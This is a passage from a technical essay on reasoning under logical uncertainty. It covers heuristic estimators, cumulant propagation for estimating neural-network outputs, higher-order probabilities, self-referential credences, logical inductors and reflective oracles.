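They know of no estimator with all six properties. A simple rule, such as taking the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound, soon fails. Suppose nobody can prove anything about two claims, A and B. The rule gives 1/2 to each of the four combinations of true and false, so the estimates add up to 2. They should add up to 1, because exactly one combination is true. An algorithm in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, satisfies the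 second and third properties for logical circuits, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates.

### Passing summaries from one step to the next

To estimate the result of a long computation, an estimator can go through the steps in order. At each step it works out a summary of the output from its summaries of the inputs. The simplest summary of an unresolved bit is the probability that it is 1.

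Let x, y and z be independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2. Let A be "x and y" and B be "x and z". The presumption of independence gives A and B a probability of 1/4 each, and "A and B" a probability of 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because "A and B" holds exactly when all three bits are 1. The step-by-step calculation is too low because it treats the x in A and the x in B as separate bits.

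An argument that points out the shared bit can correct this. The *covariance* of two quantities is the expected value of their product minus the product of their expected values. Here it follows from the layer below:

Cov(A, B) = (variance of x) × (mean of y) × (mean of z) = 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16.

Adding this to the first estimate gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is exact.

Covariances are not enough for three claims. Let C be "y and z". All three claims hold exactly when x, y and z are all 1, so the true probability of "A and B and C" is still 1/8. Assuming independence gives 1/64. Each pair has a covariance of 1/16, and including these adds 3 × 1/4 × 1/16 = 3/64, for a total of 1/16, which is half the true probability. The missing 1/16 is a third-order term, which measures how the three claims vary together beyond what their pairs account for.

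Statisticians call these terms *cumulants*. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants describe joint behaviour that the lower orders don't capture. *Cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, passes cumulants forward through a computation instead of probabilities alone. It is a kind of *moment propagation*, the general method of passing averages of quantities and of their products from step to step.

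Depth makes exact calculation difficult because each layer of multiplication doubles the order needed for an exact answer. The mean of "P and Q" depends on the covariance of P and Q. If P and Q are themselves "and" claims, their covariance depends on the joint behaviour of four quantities in the layer below. With ten layers, an exact calculation may involve products of 1,024 quantities. The number of terms also grows quickly with the order. A layer of 1,000 bits has 1,000 means, 499,500 covariances between pairs of different bits and about 166 million third-order terms for sets of three.

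A practical method has to drop most of these terms, and its probability estimates may then fall below 0 or above 1. For example, suppose exactly one of three claims is true and each has a probability of 1/3. Every pair has a covariance of −1/9. If we keep only terms up to second order, the estimated probability that all three are true is 1/27 − 3/27 = −2/27, when the true value is 0. Christiano and colleagues' version of cumulant propagation uses arguments to specify which correlations to track in a circuit. They consider it inadequate because it often returns such impossible values.

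Dropped terms can also matter more as a chain gets longer. In another of their examples, fifteen frictionless billiard balls start in random positions on the left half of a table and move in random directions. The exact state consists of 60 numbers, a horizontal and a vertical position and velocity for each ball. If we treat different balls as independent, we only need to track a distribution over the four numbers for a typical ball from one short interval to the next. After twenty seconds, this gives each ball a probability of almost exactly 1/2 of being on the left. But if all the balls move almost straight up and down, they can stay on the left without colliding. The calculation leaves this out because it gives each pair of balls a fresh chance to collide at every moment. The omission hardly affects the estimate of 1/2. After a long time, though, this kind of motion causes most of the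 small remaining bias to the left, so the method would be badly wrong about the size of that bias.

### Dependence that nobody has noticed

The shared bit x was easy to see. A more serious objection to the presumption of independence is that a dependence we haven't noticed can make an estimate badly wrong, and we can't tell this from the estimate itself.

Christiano and colleagues raise this with Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Their heuristic argument treats "this number is a sum of two nth powers" and "this number is an nth power" as independent. For n = 4, it gives a 2.8% probability that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, and accounting for the fact that multiples of a solution are also solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Two further corrections, for how fourth powers are spread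 out and for the remainders they leave when divided by 5, raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. A solution remains unlikely after accounting for each of these dependences.

For n = 3, the same argument gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. A search up to a million finds none, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

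Christiano and his co-authors reply that this revision is specific to the cubic equation, and that the basic argument is usually right when it predicts a few scattered solutions. Their example is a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, though very sparse. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

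One success and one failure don't show how often such arguments work. The paper also samples Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimates that its authors could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. It warns against taking this figure too seriously, since without a formal estimator the authors' own judgement decides what is convincing. The figure also doesn't measure how often the arguments' conclusions are true.

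A deeper reply is that a dependence large enough to ruin an estimate should have a discoverable reason. In 2023, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal *no-coincidence principle* that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has an explanation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had made a similar conjecture in 2022, that every true mathematical sentence has a heuristic argument that makes it plausible. If so, some argument would always correct an estimate like the one for cubes.

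In 2025, Neyman stated a version for reversible circuits, the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*. These circuits map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. If the outputs behaved randomly, about 2^n of the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros would have outputs that also end in n zeros. For n = 10 that is 1,024 inputs, so a circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that some efficient checker meets two conditions.

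- For every circuit with no such input, there is a short argument that the checker accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, the checker accepts no argument at all.

The arguments can be weaker than proofs, because the checker is allowed to be wrong about a few circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed wide random neural networks as another setting for the conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a short argument exists. A bounded reasoner would still have to find that argument, and the conjecture doesn't limit how long the search takes.

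### Estimating one's own later estimate

A heuristic estimator also has to combine arguments about the same quantity. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues looked for a principle that would determine how to do this, starting from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Write G(Y | S) for the estimate of Y from a set of arguments S, and let T be a larger set that contains S. Since G is a program, G(Y | T) is a mathematical quantity like any other, and the estimator can be asked to estimate it from S alone. The first proposed principle, *iterated estimation*, requires that

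G(G(Y | T) | S) = G(Y | S).

In the square-root example, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5. At that point, the estimator's prediction of its estimate after the second proof should also be 90.5, although the second proof will in fact lower the estimate to 90. This prediction refers to the second proof without using what it proves. If the estimator could predict the direction of the change, it should already have adjusted its estimate.

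The second principle, *error orthogonality*, covers errors that another estimate could predict. It requires that

G((Y − G(Y | T)) × G(X | S₁) | S₂) = 0,

where S₁ and S₂ are any two sets of arguments contained in T. Suppose the estimate of the twenty-digit sum tended to be too low whenever the estimate of its first digit was high. Then adding a small multiple of the second estimate to the first would improve it, so the estimator would be wasting information it already had.

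In ordinary probability theory, conditional expected values satisfy both laws automatically. For heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues found two difficulties. First, a program could satisfy iterated estimation just by checking whether its input has the form G(Y | T) and, if so, returning G(Y | S), without estimating any other quantity better. Second, the principles give little help in designing G. Even the simplest equation that follows from them involves G's estimate of the output of its own code, which nobody has written yet.

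One attempted repair replaces the outer estimate with an average over many similar problems. Given a probability distribution over quantities Y, an estimate f is *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f) × X is 0. For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate removes the error.

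This suggests combining arguments by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of several estimates with the smallest average squared error. But the weights depend on how strongly the estimates overlap, and Christiano and colleagues show that the overlap can be very hard to compute. Their test problem is the expected product of n normally distributed variables, each with mean 0. For four variables it is

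Cov(1,2) × Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3) × Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4) × Cov(2,3).

Each way of dividing the variables into pairs gives one term, so twenty variables give 654,729,075 terms. A heuristic argument might efficiently add up some large, regular subset of them. If two arguments have no terms in common, the best combination is their sum, and if they cover the same terms, one of them is redundant. If they share only some terms, the weights for combining them depend on how many they share. Counting the shared terms is *#P-hard*, which means at least as hard as counting the combinations of truth values that make a compound claim true.

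Random sampling can estimate the number of shared terms, but the guaranteed running time of their method grows steeply when the two arguments cover almost the same terms. They conjecture that no efficient method, linear or not, can combine such arguments with perfect accuracy.

A second test problem shows that an accurate method can give impossible estimates. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row, with no two from the same column. One estimate uses only the row totals, another only the column totals, and a third only the grand total. Regression combines the three accurately, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a table with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative.

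A more natural combination multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the estimate from the grand total. For a table with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), the three estimates are 1, 1 and 9/8, so the combination is 8/9, close to the true permanent of 1. It is never negative for such tables, and the presumption of independence supports it, but it is not accurate in the sense that the repair requires.

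The choice of distribution is also arbitrary. A single claim such as "g(f(7)) = 1" does not determine which distribution of similar claims to use, and different choices can require different estimates. Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for their two original principles, and they have no replacement they find satisfactory.

They also leave open how to handle selective arguments. If Y is a long sum and somebody supplies only its positive terms, an estimator that ignores how those terms were selected will greatly overestimate Y.

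### The best estimate that polynomial time allows

Another approach is to take the distribution as given and look for the best estimate an efficient program can make. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) defines the expected value of a logically uncertain answer in terms of average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs.

Suppose the inputs x come from a given probability distribution and f(x) is the number to estimate. A polynomial-time program P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* for f if no other polynomial-time program has a smaller average squared error, except by an amount that vanishes quickly as the inputs get larger. For example, if f(x) is a bit that efficient programs can't predict better than a coin toss, then the program that always answers 1/2 is optimal, even though f(x) is always 0 or 1.

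No efficient program can find a lasting pattern in an optimal estimator's errors, which is a strong form of the accuracy that Christiano and colleagues wanted. If some efficiently computable predictor were correlated with the errors, adding a multiple of it to the estimate would reduce the average squared error, so the estimator would not have been optimal.

This determines how estimates combine. If P₁ and P₂ have errors that no efficient program can predict, then their sum does too, so P₁ + P₂ is an optimal estimator for f₁ + f₂. The product P₁P₂, however, is not always an optimal estimator for f₁f₂. If the bits x, y and z from the earlier example were each unpredictable and unrelated, the best estimates for A and B would be 1/4 each, but the best estimate for "A and B" would be 1/8, not 1/16. Under some technical conditions, multiplying the estimates does work when the two problems have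 independent inputs. Kosoy finds many such parallels with classical probability theory.

Some problems may have no optimal estimator. There might be a program that takes n² steps, a better one that takes n³, a still better one that takes n⁴, and so on without end. A short hint for each input size, such as which of several methods to use, can get around this. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in some settings. Kosoy also proves completeness results, which identify the hardest problems in a class, meaning those for which an optimal estimator would provide optimal estimators for all the others.

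This theory defines a good answer for chained claims of any depth but gives no method for finding it. Optimal estimators for f and g do not generally yield one for g(f(x)), because g(f(x)) is a new problem with its own best estimate. Optimality also describes a program's average performance on large inputs, so it guarantees nothing about a single case, and neither do the theorems about logical inductors.

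### Estimating a network's output without running it

Several of the researchers behind heuristic estimators worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to understand and control AI systems. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organisation adopted a more specific goal in 2025, which was to estimate properties of neural network outputs better than random sampling does. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this goal, the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that an algorithm that exploits the structure of a computation can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. The algorithm would read an explanation of that structure in a formal language, and *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

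Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for one kind of network. A *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of n numbers, forms n weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. The number n is the network's *width*, and the number of hidden layers, L, is its chained depth. The weights are random, but the algorithm can read them. It estimates the network's average output when the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution.

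Sampling runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. Its mean squared error is the variance of a single run divided by N. The new method uses cumulant propagation, which passes all cumulants up to some order K through the layers without running any inputs. The weighted sums introduce no new error, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its parts. The fixed functions introduce error because the method approximates their effect by cutting off an infinite series.

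The theorem covers networks of any fixed depth whose fixed functions are polynomials. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of the new method needs time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n, provided ε² is at most about 1/n². With K = 2, for instance, it takes about as long as running n samples, but its error shrinks like 1/n² as the network gets wider, rather than like 1/n.

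Wu and colleagues then tested networks of width 256 whose activation function replaces negative numbers with 0, a case the theorem does not cover. They varied K from 1 to 4 and used about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. The table compares the best versions of their method with sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
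|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger once K reaches 4 |

At this width, the advantage therefore disappears as depth increases, and tracking more cumulants does not restore it. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends on K. Going from two layers to eight would multiply this bound by 4^K, which is 256 for K = 4. According to the theorem, the new method would again have the advantage on a wide enough eight-layer network. But nobody knows whether any such method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the permitted error becomes very small.

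The method must take special care with repeated numbers, like the x that appeared in both A and B. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different numbers in a layer is small, so its higher powers soon become negligible. A number's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate more precisely the terms in which the same number appears more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the overall algorithm as a form of the 2022 method and credits such details for its low error.

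The method does especially well with rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that its average output was the probability of crossing a high threshold. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing 0 when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. For probabilities a hundred times lower, the new method's relative error was still under 30%. A bounded reasoner that relies on sampling might never see a rare failure somewhere in a long computation.

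These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not elapsed time. In the current implementation, operations that make up only a small part of the count take most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to solve this.

Trained networks are harder to handle. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples. They suggest this may be because their guarantees hold only for random weights. Training selects weights that work well together, so it can create strong dependences where a random network has only weak ones. They expect that estimating the outputs of trained networks will require access to their training history, to separate the structured part of the weights from the random part. The programs f and g are closer to trained networks, since somebody wrote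 them for a purpose and their parts may depend on each other by design.

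## Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An unnoticed dependence can overturn a heuristic estimate, so a careful reasoner may want to record how much it trusts each estimate. If its credence that g(f(7)) = 1 is 0.4, it might also be 90% sure that 0.4 is about right. But the 90% is another estimate, which seems to need its own credence, and so on without end. A bounded reasoner has to stop somewhere, so it matters how much the omitted layers could change its answer.

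### Doubts about doubts

A reasoner can be uncertain about a claim without being uncertain about its probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair is unsure how it will land but has no doubt that the probability of heads is 1/2. A bounded reasoner is seldom this sure of the probabilities it assigns to logical claims, because it may have carried out the procedure that produces them badly or not finished it.

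David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that doubts about our own reasoning ought to destroy belief altogether. Whenever we reach a conclusion, we should lower our confidence to allow for the chance that our faculties misled us. Our judgement of our faculties may be mistaken too, so we should make a second allowance, then a third, and so on. Hume thought nothing finite could survive endless reductions, so none of the original belief should remain. He did not expect this to happen to anybody, because he thought people could not keep up such strained reasoning for more than a step or two.

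However, a probability can be reduced endlessly and still stay above zero if the reductions shrink quickly enough. For example, 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on never falls below 0.89. Hume also treats a faulty judgement as if it made the conclusion false, but a bookkeeper who adds carelessly can still get the right total.

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.9 if the reasoner assessed it soundly and 0.5 if not, and that the same two numbers apply to the claim "I assessed it soundly", to the assessment of that assessment, and so on. Then at every layer:

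Pr(claim) = 0.5 + 0.4 × Pr(the assessment was sound).

Without any doubt about the assessment, the credence is 0.9. One layer of doubt lowers it to 0.86, a second to 0.844 and a third to about 0.838, and infinitely many layers lower it only to 0.833. Deeper doubts have less effect, as the deepest links did in the snake report. If the figures of 0.9 and 0.5 are right, a reasoner that stops after three layers can be off by at most 0.4³, or 0.064, regardless of what the deeper layers would have added.

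When betting on a claim, a coherent reasoner can drop the layers of probability. *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987) argues that a single joint distribution can always replace probabilities of probabilities. Suppose the reasoner thinks a more careful analysis would give "g(f(7)) = 1" a probability of either 0.3 or 0.5, and finds these equally likely. The joint distribution has four cases.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
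|---|---|---|
| Careful analysis gives 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Careful analysis gives 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first column adds up to 0.4, so a bet on the claim is worth the same as it would be to someone with a plain credence of 0.4. The layers still provide information about how more thinking might change that credence. Another reasoner might give careful analysis a 0.4 probability of proving the claim and a 0.6 probability of refuting it. Its credence is also 0.4, but it has much more to gain from the analysis.

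### Whose probability is the inner one?

A higher-order claim can refer to the credence a reasoner has, the one it will have later, or the one it ought to have. Different rules suit each.

Gaifman worked out one set of rules in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1986). In this theory, "the probability of A is between 0.3 and 0.5" is an event, so it has a probability too. The inner probability belongs to a better judge, such as an expert or the reasoner itself after more thought. The main condition is that the reasoner defers to this judge. Given that the judge's probability for A is between a and b, the reasoner's probability for A must also be between a and b.

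This kind of deference stops the regress after one step. Suppose L is a complete list of the judge's credences, and let C be the claim that the judge's credences are exactly those on L. Given C, the reasoner's credence in C is 1. Since the reasoner defers to the judge on every claim, including C, L must also give C a credence of 1. So the judge is certain of its own credences, and asking how sure it is of them adds nothing.

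That is reasonable if the judge is an expert who can look up her own opinions. It is harder to accept if the inner probability is the credence that the reasoner *ought* to have now, because then nobody with the right credences could doubt that those credences were right. Dorst (2018) argues in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* that such doubt is often rational. One reason is that people disagree. If two people have studied the same code for f and g and reached different credences, each has some reason to wonder whether she judged the evidence correctly. A person who could never rationally wonder about this would have no reason to care what the other thought.

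Dorst's example is the paper's thesis. Dorst is confident of it because the arguments seem good, but arguments for earlier theses also seemed good and later turned out to be weak. A small model of this situation has four possibilities, and the right credence in the thesis is either 0.7 or 0.6.

| Thesis | Right credence in the thesis | Credence in this possibility if 0.7 is right | Credence in this possibility if 0.6 is right |
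|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| true | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| false | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| false | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Suppose the right credence in the thesis is 0.7 and Dorst has the credences in the third column. Dorst's credence in the thesis is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.7, as it should be. But Dorst's credence that 0.7 is the right figure is only 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, which leaves a credence of 0.25 that the right figure is 0.6. On average, Dorst expects the right credence to be 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.675. The first-order credence of 0.7 is therefore rational even though it differs from Dorst's best estimate of the rational credence.

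The rule of deferring exactly also fails in this model. Given that 0.7 is right, the credence in the thesis should be 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8, not 0.7. The original 0.7 included some allowance for the chance that it was wrong, and learning that it was right removes the need for that allowance. Dorst discusses a weaker rule, *Simple Trust*, which allows a great deal of self-doubt. It requires only that one's own credence be at least t, given that the right credence is at least t. The thesis passes this test, since 0.8 is more than 0.7.

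Dorst goes further and argues that *epistemic akrasia*, in which a person's opinions don't match her opinions about what she should think, can be rational. Many philosophers disagree, because "this is true, but I shouldn't believe it" sounds absurd. In the model, ordinary self-doubt can produce a gap of 0.025, which is not absurd. The model gives much less support to the idea that someone could rationally be confident of a claim while confident that she shouldn't be. All its credences obey the laws of probability, so it describes a reasoner who may have weighed the evidence badly, not one who hasn't finished a calculation.

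### A sentence about its own probability

A reasoner whose language can describe its own credences can't always know exactly what they are, even with unlimited time to think, although this looks much easier than knowing what they should be. Exact self-knowledge means that whenever the reasoner's credence in a claim is c, it is certain that the credence is c. A coherent reasoner can't have such knowledge about the sentence X, defined as "my credence in X is below 0.8".

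1. If its credence in X is below 0.8, it is certain of that. But X is equivalent to exactly that claim, so its credence in X must be 1, which is not below 0.8.
2. If its credence in X is 0.8 or more, it is certain of that too. This makes it certain that X is false, so its credence in X must be 0, which is below 0.8.

No credence in X works. Lakemeyer and Levesque's reasoner could know exactly what it believed at its own level because their language can't express a sentence like X.

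X resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which Tarski used to prove that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two common responses to Tarski's theorem. One is to discuss a language's truths only in a separate, richer language. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but then a great many useful sentences about the language may lose their truth values along with the paradoxical ones. *How to express self-referential probability* applies the second response to credences. It states the principle of self-knowledge with a truth predicate, so that a reasoner must be certain that its credence is at least 0.8 only if it is *true* that its credence is at least 0.8. The principle doesn't apply if the sentence about the reasoner's credence is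 neither true nor false.

The paper that MIRI was announcing, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, takes a different approach. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol P for the reasoner's own probabilities, provided that self-knowledge is very slightly inexact. Their *reflection principle* covers every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

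if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the reasoner's credence in a claim is 0.4, the reasoner is therefore certain that the credence is between 0.39 and 0.41, and also that it is between 0.3999 and 0.4001. The principle never makes the reasoner certain that the credence is exactly 0.4, because the interval from a to b is *open*, meaning it excludes its endpoints.

For X, this is just enough to avoid the contradiction. If P(X) were below 0.8, some open interval ending at 0.8 would contain it, so the reasoner would be certain that P(X) was below 0.8, and hence certain of X. If P(X) were above 0.8, the reasoner would be certain of that and give X a credence of 0. So P(X) must be 0.8. No open interval that contains 0.8 lies entirely on one side of it, so the reasoner never has to be certain which side its credence is on.

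P(X) is exactly 0.8, not below it, so X is false. The reasoner nevertheless gives X a credence of 0.8. It is certain that this credence is within any ordinary positive fraction of 0.8, however small, yet it is 80% confident that the credence is slightly below 0.8. These beliefs are consistent only because some models of arithmetic contain extra numbers that allow gaps smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. The loss is tiny in practice, since the reasoner still knows its credences to any number of decimal places.

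Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable credences exist. For any set of coherent credences, we can ask which coherent credences would describe that set correctly, and the theorem guarantees that some set correctly describes itself, without identifying which one. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof gives no way to compute the credences. No proof could, because no program can compute credences that are coherent over all of arithmetic. The result shows that accurate self-knowledge and coherence are compatible, but a bounded reasoner can't use it to obtain either.

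### Logical inductors and their own prices

Logical inductors are a computable counterpart, since they also assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about such probabilities, all from the requirement that no efficient trader can exploit a market that uses the inductor's probabilities as prices.

In the table, Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, and Eₙ(X) is the expected value of a quantity X on day n. The sentences φₙ and the quantities Xₙ form sequences that a program can write out efficiently. Day m is a day after n given by a rule such as m = 2^n. The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides goes to 0 as n grows.

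| Property | In symbols | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | if a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b by a small margin, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") ≈ 1 | a range for today's price |
| Resistance to paradox | if χₙ is "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8", then Pₙ(χₙ) ≈ 0.8 | a sentence about its own price today |
| Expectations of probabilities | Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₙ(φₙ)") | the expected value of today's price |
| Iterated expectations | Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₙ(Xₙ)") | the expected value of today's expectation |
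| No expected net update | Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)") | the expected value of a later price |
| Self-trust | roughly, the day-n probability of φₙ, given that Pₘ(φₙ) > p, is at least p | a claim and its later price |

Introspection works because traders can see the day's prices. Suppose "g(f(n)) = 1" costs 40 cents today. A share in "today's price of that sentence is between 35 and 45 cents" will pay a dollar once the deductive process has recalculated the day's prices, so anyone who can buy it for 70 cents makes a profit. Since no efficient trader can do this forever, the price of the second sentence approaches a dollar. Similarly, if today's price is outside the stated range by more than a small margin, the price of the second sentence approaches 0. The margin may shrink to 0 as n grows, but some margin is always needed, because traders' orders vary continuously with prices and can't switch abruptly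 from buying to selling when the price crosses 35 cents. As in the 2013 result, self-knowledge is accurate except right at the edge of a range.

Continuity also explains how the prices of the paradoxical sentences behave. If the price of χₙ were 70 cents, χₙ would be true and a buyer would gain 30 cents. If it were 90 cents, χₙ would be false and a seller would gain 90 cents. To prevent traders from repeating these trades forever, the price has to settle so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁ to χₙ repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 80% as n grows. The price is therefore sometimes slightly below 80 cents and sometimes not. This seems more natural than the 2013 reasoner's response, which is to give a credence of 0.8 to a single false sentence.

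The inductor can handle further layers by treating each one as a new sequence of claims. If the price of "g(f(n)) = 1" approaches 0.4, then by introspection the price of "my credence in that is above 0.35" approaches 1. The sentences "I am at least 90% sure that my credence is above 0.35" form another efficient sequence, so the theorem applies again and their prices also approach 1. This works for any fixed number of layers. If the number of layers grows with n, the theorem still covers the outermost one, because the sentences remain short enough to write out. The inductor then learns whether its price for the claim one layer down is above or below a threshold. Each application guarantees accuracy only from some unknown day onwards, which may be much later for the fifth layer than for the first.

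The theorem about net updates concerns the inductor's future prices. If the inductor expected its price for a claim to rise from 0.4 today to an average of 0.5 by day m, a trader could buy today and sell at the higher price. The current price must therefore include any change that the inductor can predict. This is the *iterated estimation* that Christiano and colleagues wanted from heuristic estimators, and logical inductors achieve it in the limit. A logical inductor can't sustain a gap between its credence today and its expected credence later, whereas Dorst's model allowed a lasting gap between a credence of 0.7 and an expected right credence of 0.675.

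Self-trust is stronger because it also covers what the inductor would believe if it knew its later probability for a claim. An inductor that currently gives a claim a probability of 0.3 will give it at least about 0.95 on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% sure of it. The inductor treats its later confidence as good evidence, presumably the result of a proof or pattern it hasn't yet found. This has the same form as Dorst's rule of Simple Trust, with the later credence in place of the right one.

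The exact statement is more careful. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Let H be 0 if the later price Pₘ(φₙ) is no higher than p, and let it rise smoothly to 1 as the price goes from p to slightly above it. Then, up to an error that goes to 0:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × H) ≥ p × Eₙ(H).

Dividing both sides by Eₙ(H) gives the rough version in the table. Replacing H with a sharp cut-off would make the statement false. For example, φₙ could be the sentence "my credence in φₙ on day m will be below 0.5". If that later credence is 0.5 or more, φₙ is certainly false, so the inductor should not defer to it. With the smooth version, the inductor can give φₙ a probability of about 0.5 if its later credence is extremely close to 0.5, and near 0 if its later credence is exactly 0.5. It can therefore trust its later credences in ordinary cases and still predict where a paradox will make them misleading.

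Like the inductor's other guarantees, these have no bound on how long they take to hold. Self-trust also only relates the inductor's present prices to its later ones. It is useful if the later prices are better, which is true in the limit but may not be true in the short run.

### Reasoners that model each other

Beliefs about beliefs become harder to manage when a second reasoner is involved. If a single reasoner is certain of its own credences, extra layers add little, because it knows whether a statement like "I am 90% sure that my credence is above 0.35" is true. Two reasoners' beliefs about each other's beliefs don't simplify in this way. In one standard logic of probabilistic belief, with finitely many basic claims and a finite list of permitted probabilities, a single introspective reasoner has finitely many possible states of belief, but two reasoners with beliefs about each other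 have uncountably many.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code. If the first player will choose heads and the second predicts this, the second will choose tails. But if the first predicts *that*, it will choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it chooses heads. If each program tried to predict the other by running it, neither would ever finish, because each would be simulating a simulation of itself. A device that could tell whether any ordinary program halts would not help, because the players would then be programs that use the device, and the device can't predict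 those in general.

Fallenstein and colleagues replace the endless simulation with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can query. Each query is whether the probability that some program M returns 1 is greater than p, where M may query the same oracle.

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever probability of yes makes all its answers consistent.

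The third rule prevents the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.8, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 0.8, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always return 0. If it were below 0.8, the oracle would answer no and the program would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.8, which the oracle produces by answering no 80% of the time. Random answers avoid the contradiction here, as inexact self-knowledge did for the sentence X. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can be consistent for all such programs at once.

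A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating the other players. Suppose it expects payoffs of u₀ from action 0 and u₁ from action 1, both between 0 and 1. It describes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1) ÷ 2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. A yes means that action 1 is at least as good, and a no means that action 0 is. For example, if action 0 pays 0.8 and action 1 pays 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the player takes action 0. The payoffs may depend on the actions of the other players, who also consult the oracle.

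In Matching Pennies, let s be the probability that the first player chooses heads and t the probability that the second does. The first player asks whether t is greater than 1/2, and the second asks whether 1 − s is. If t were greater than 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and t would be 0, a contradiction. Any other value of s or t except 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so both must be 1/2. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some oracle leads them to play it.

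The second half of that theorem implies that the oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each must keep left or right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so are both keeping right and both tossing a coin. The drivers' reasoning doesn't determine which one they play, so they coordinate only because they consult the same oracle.

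### What a reflective oracle costs

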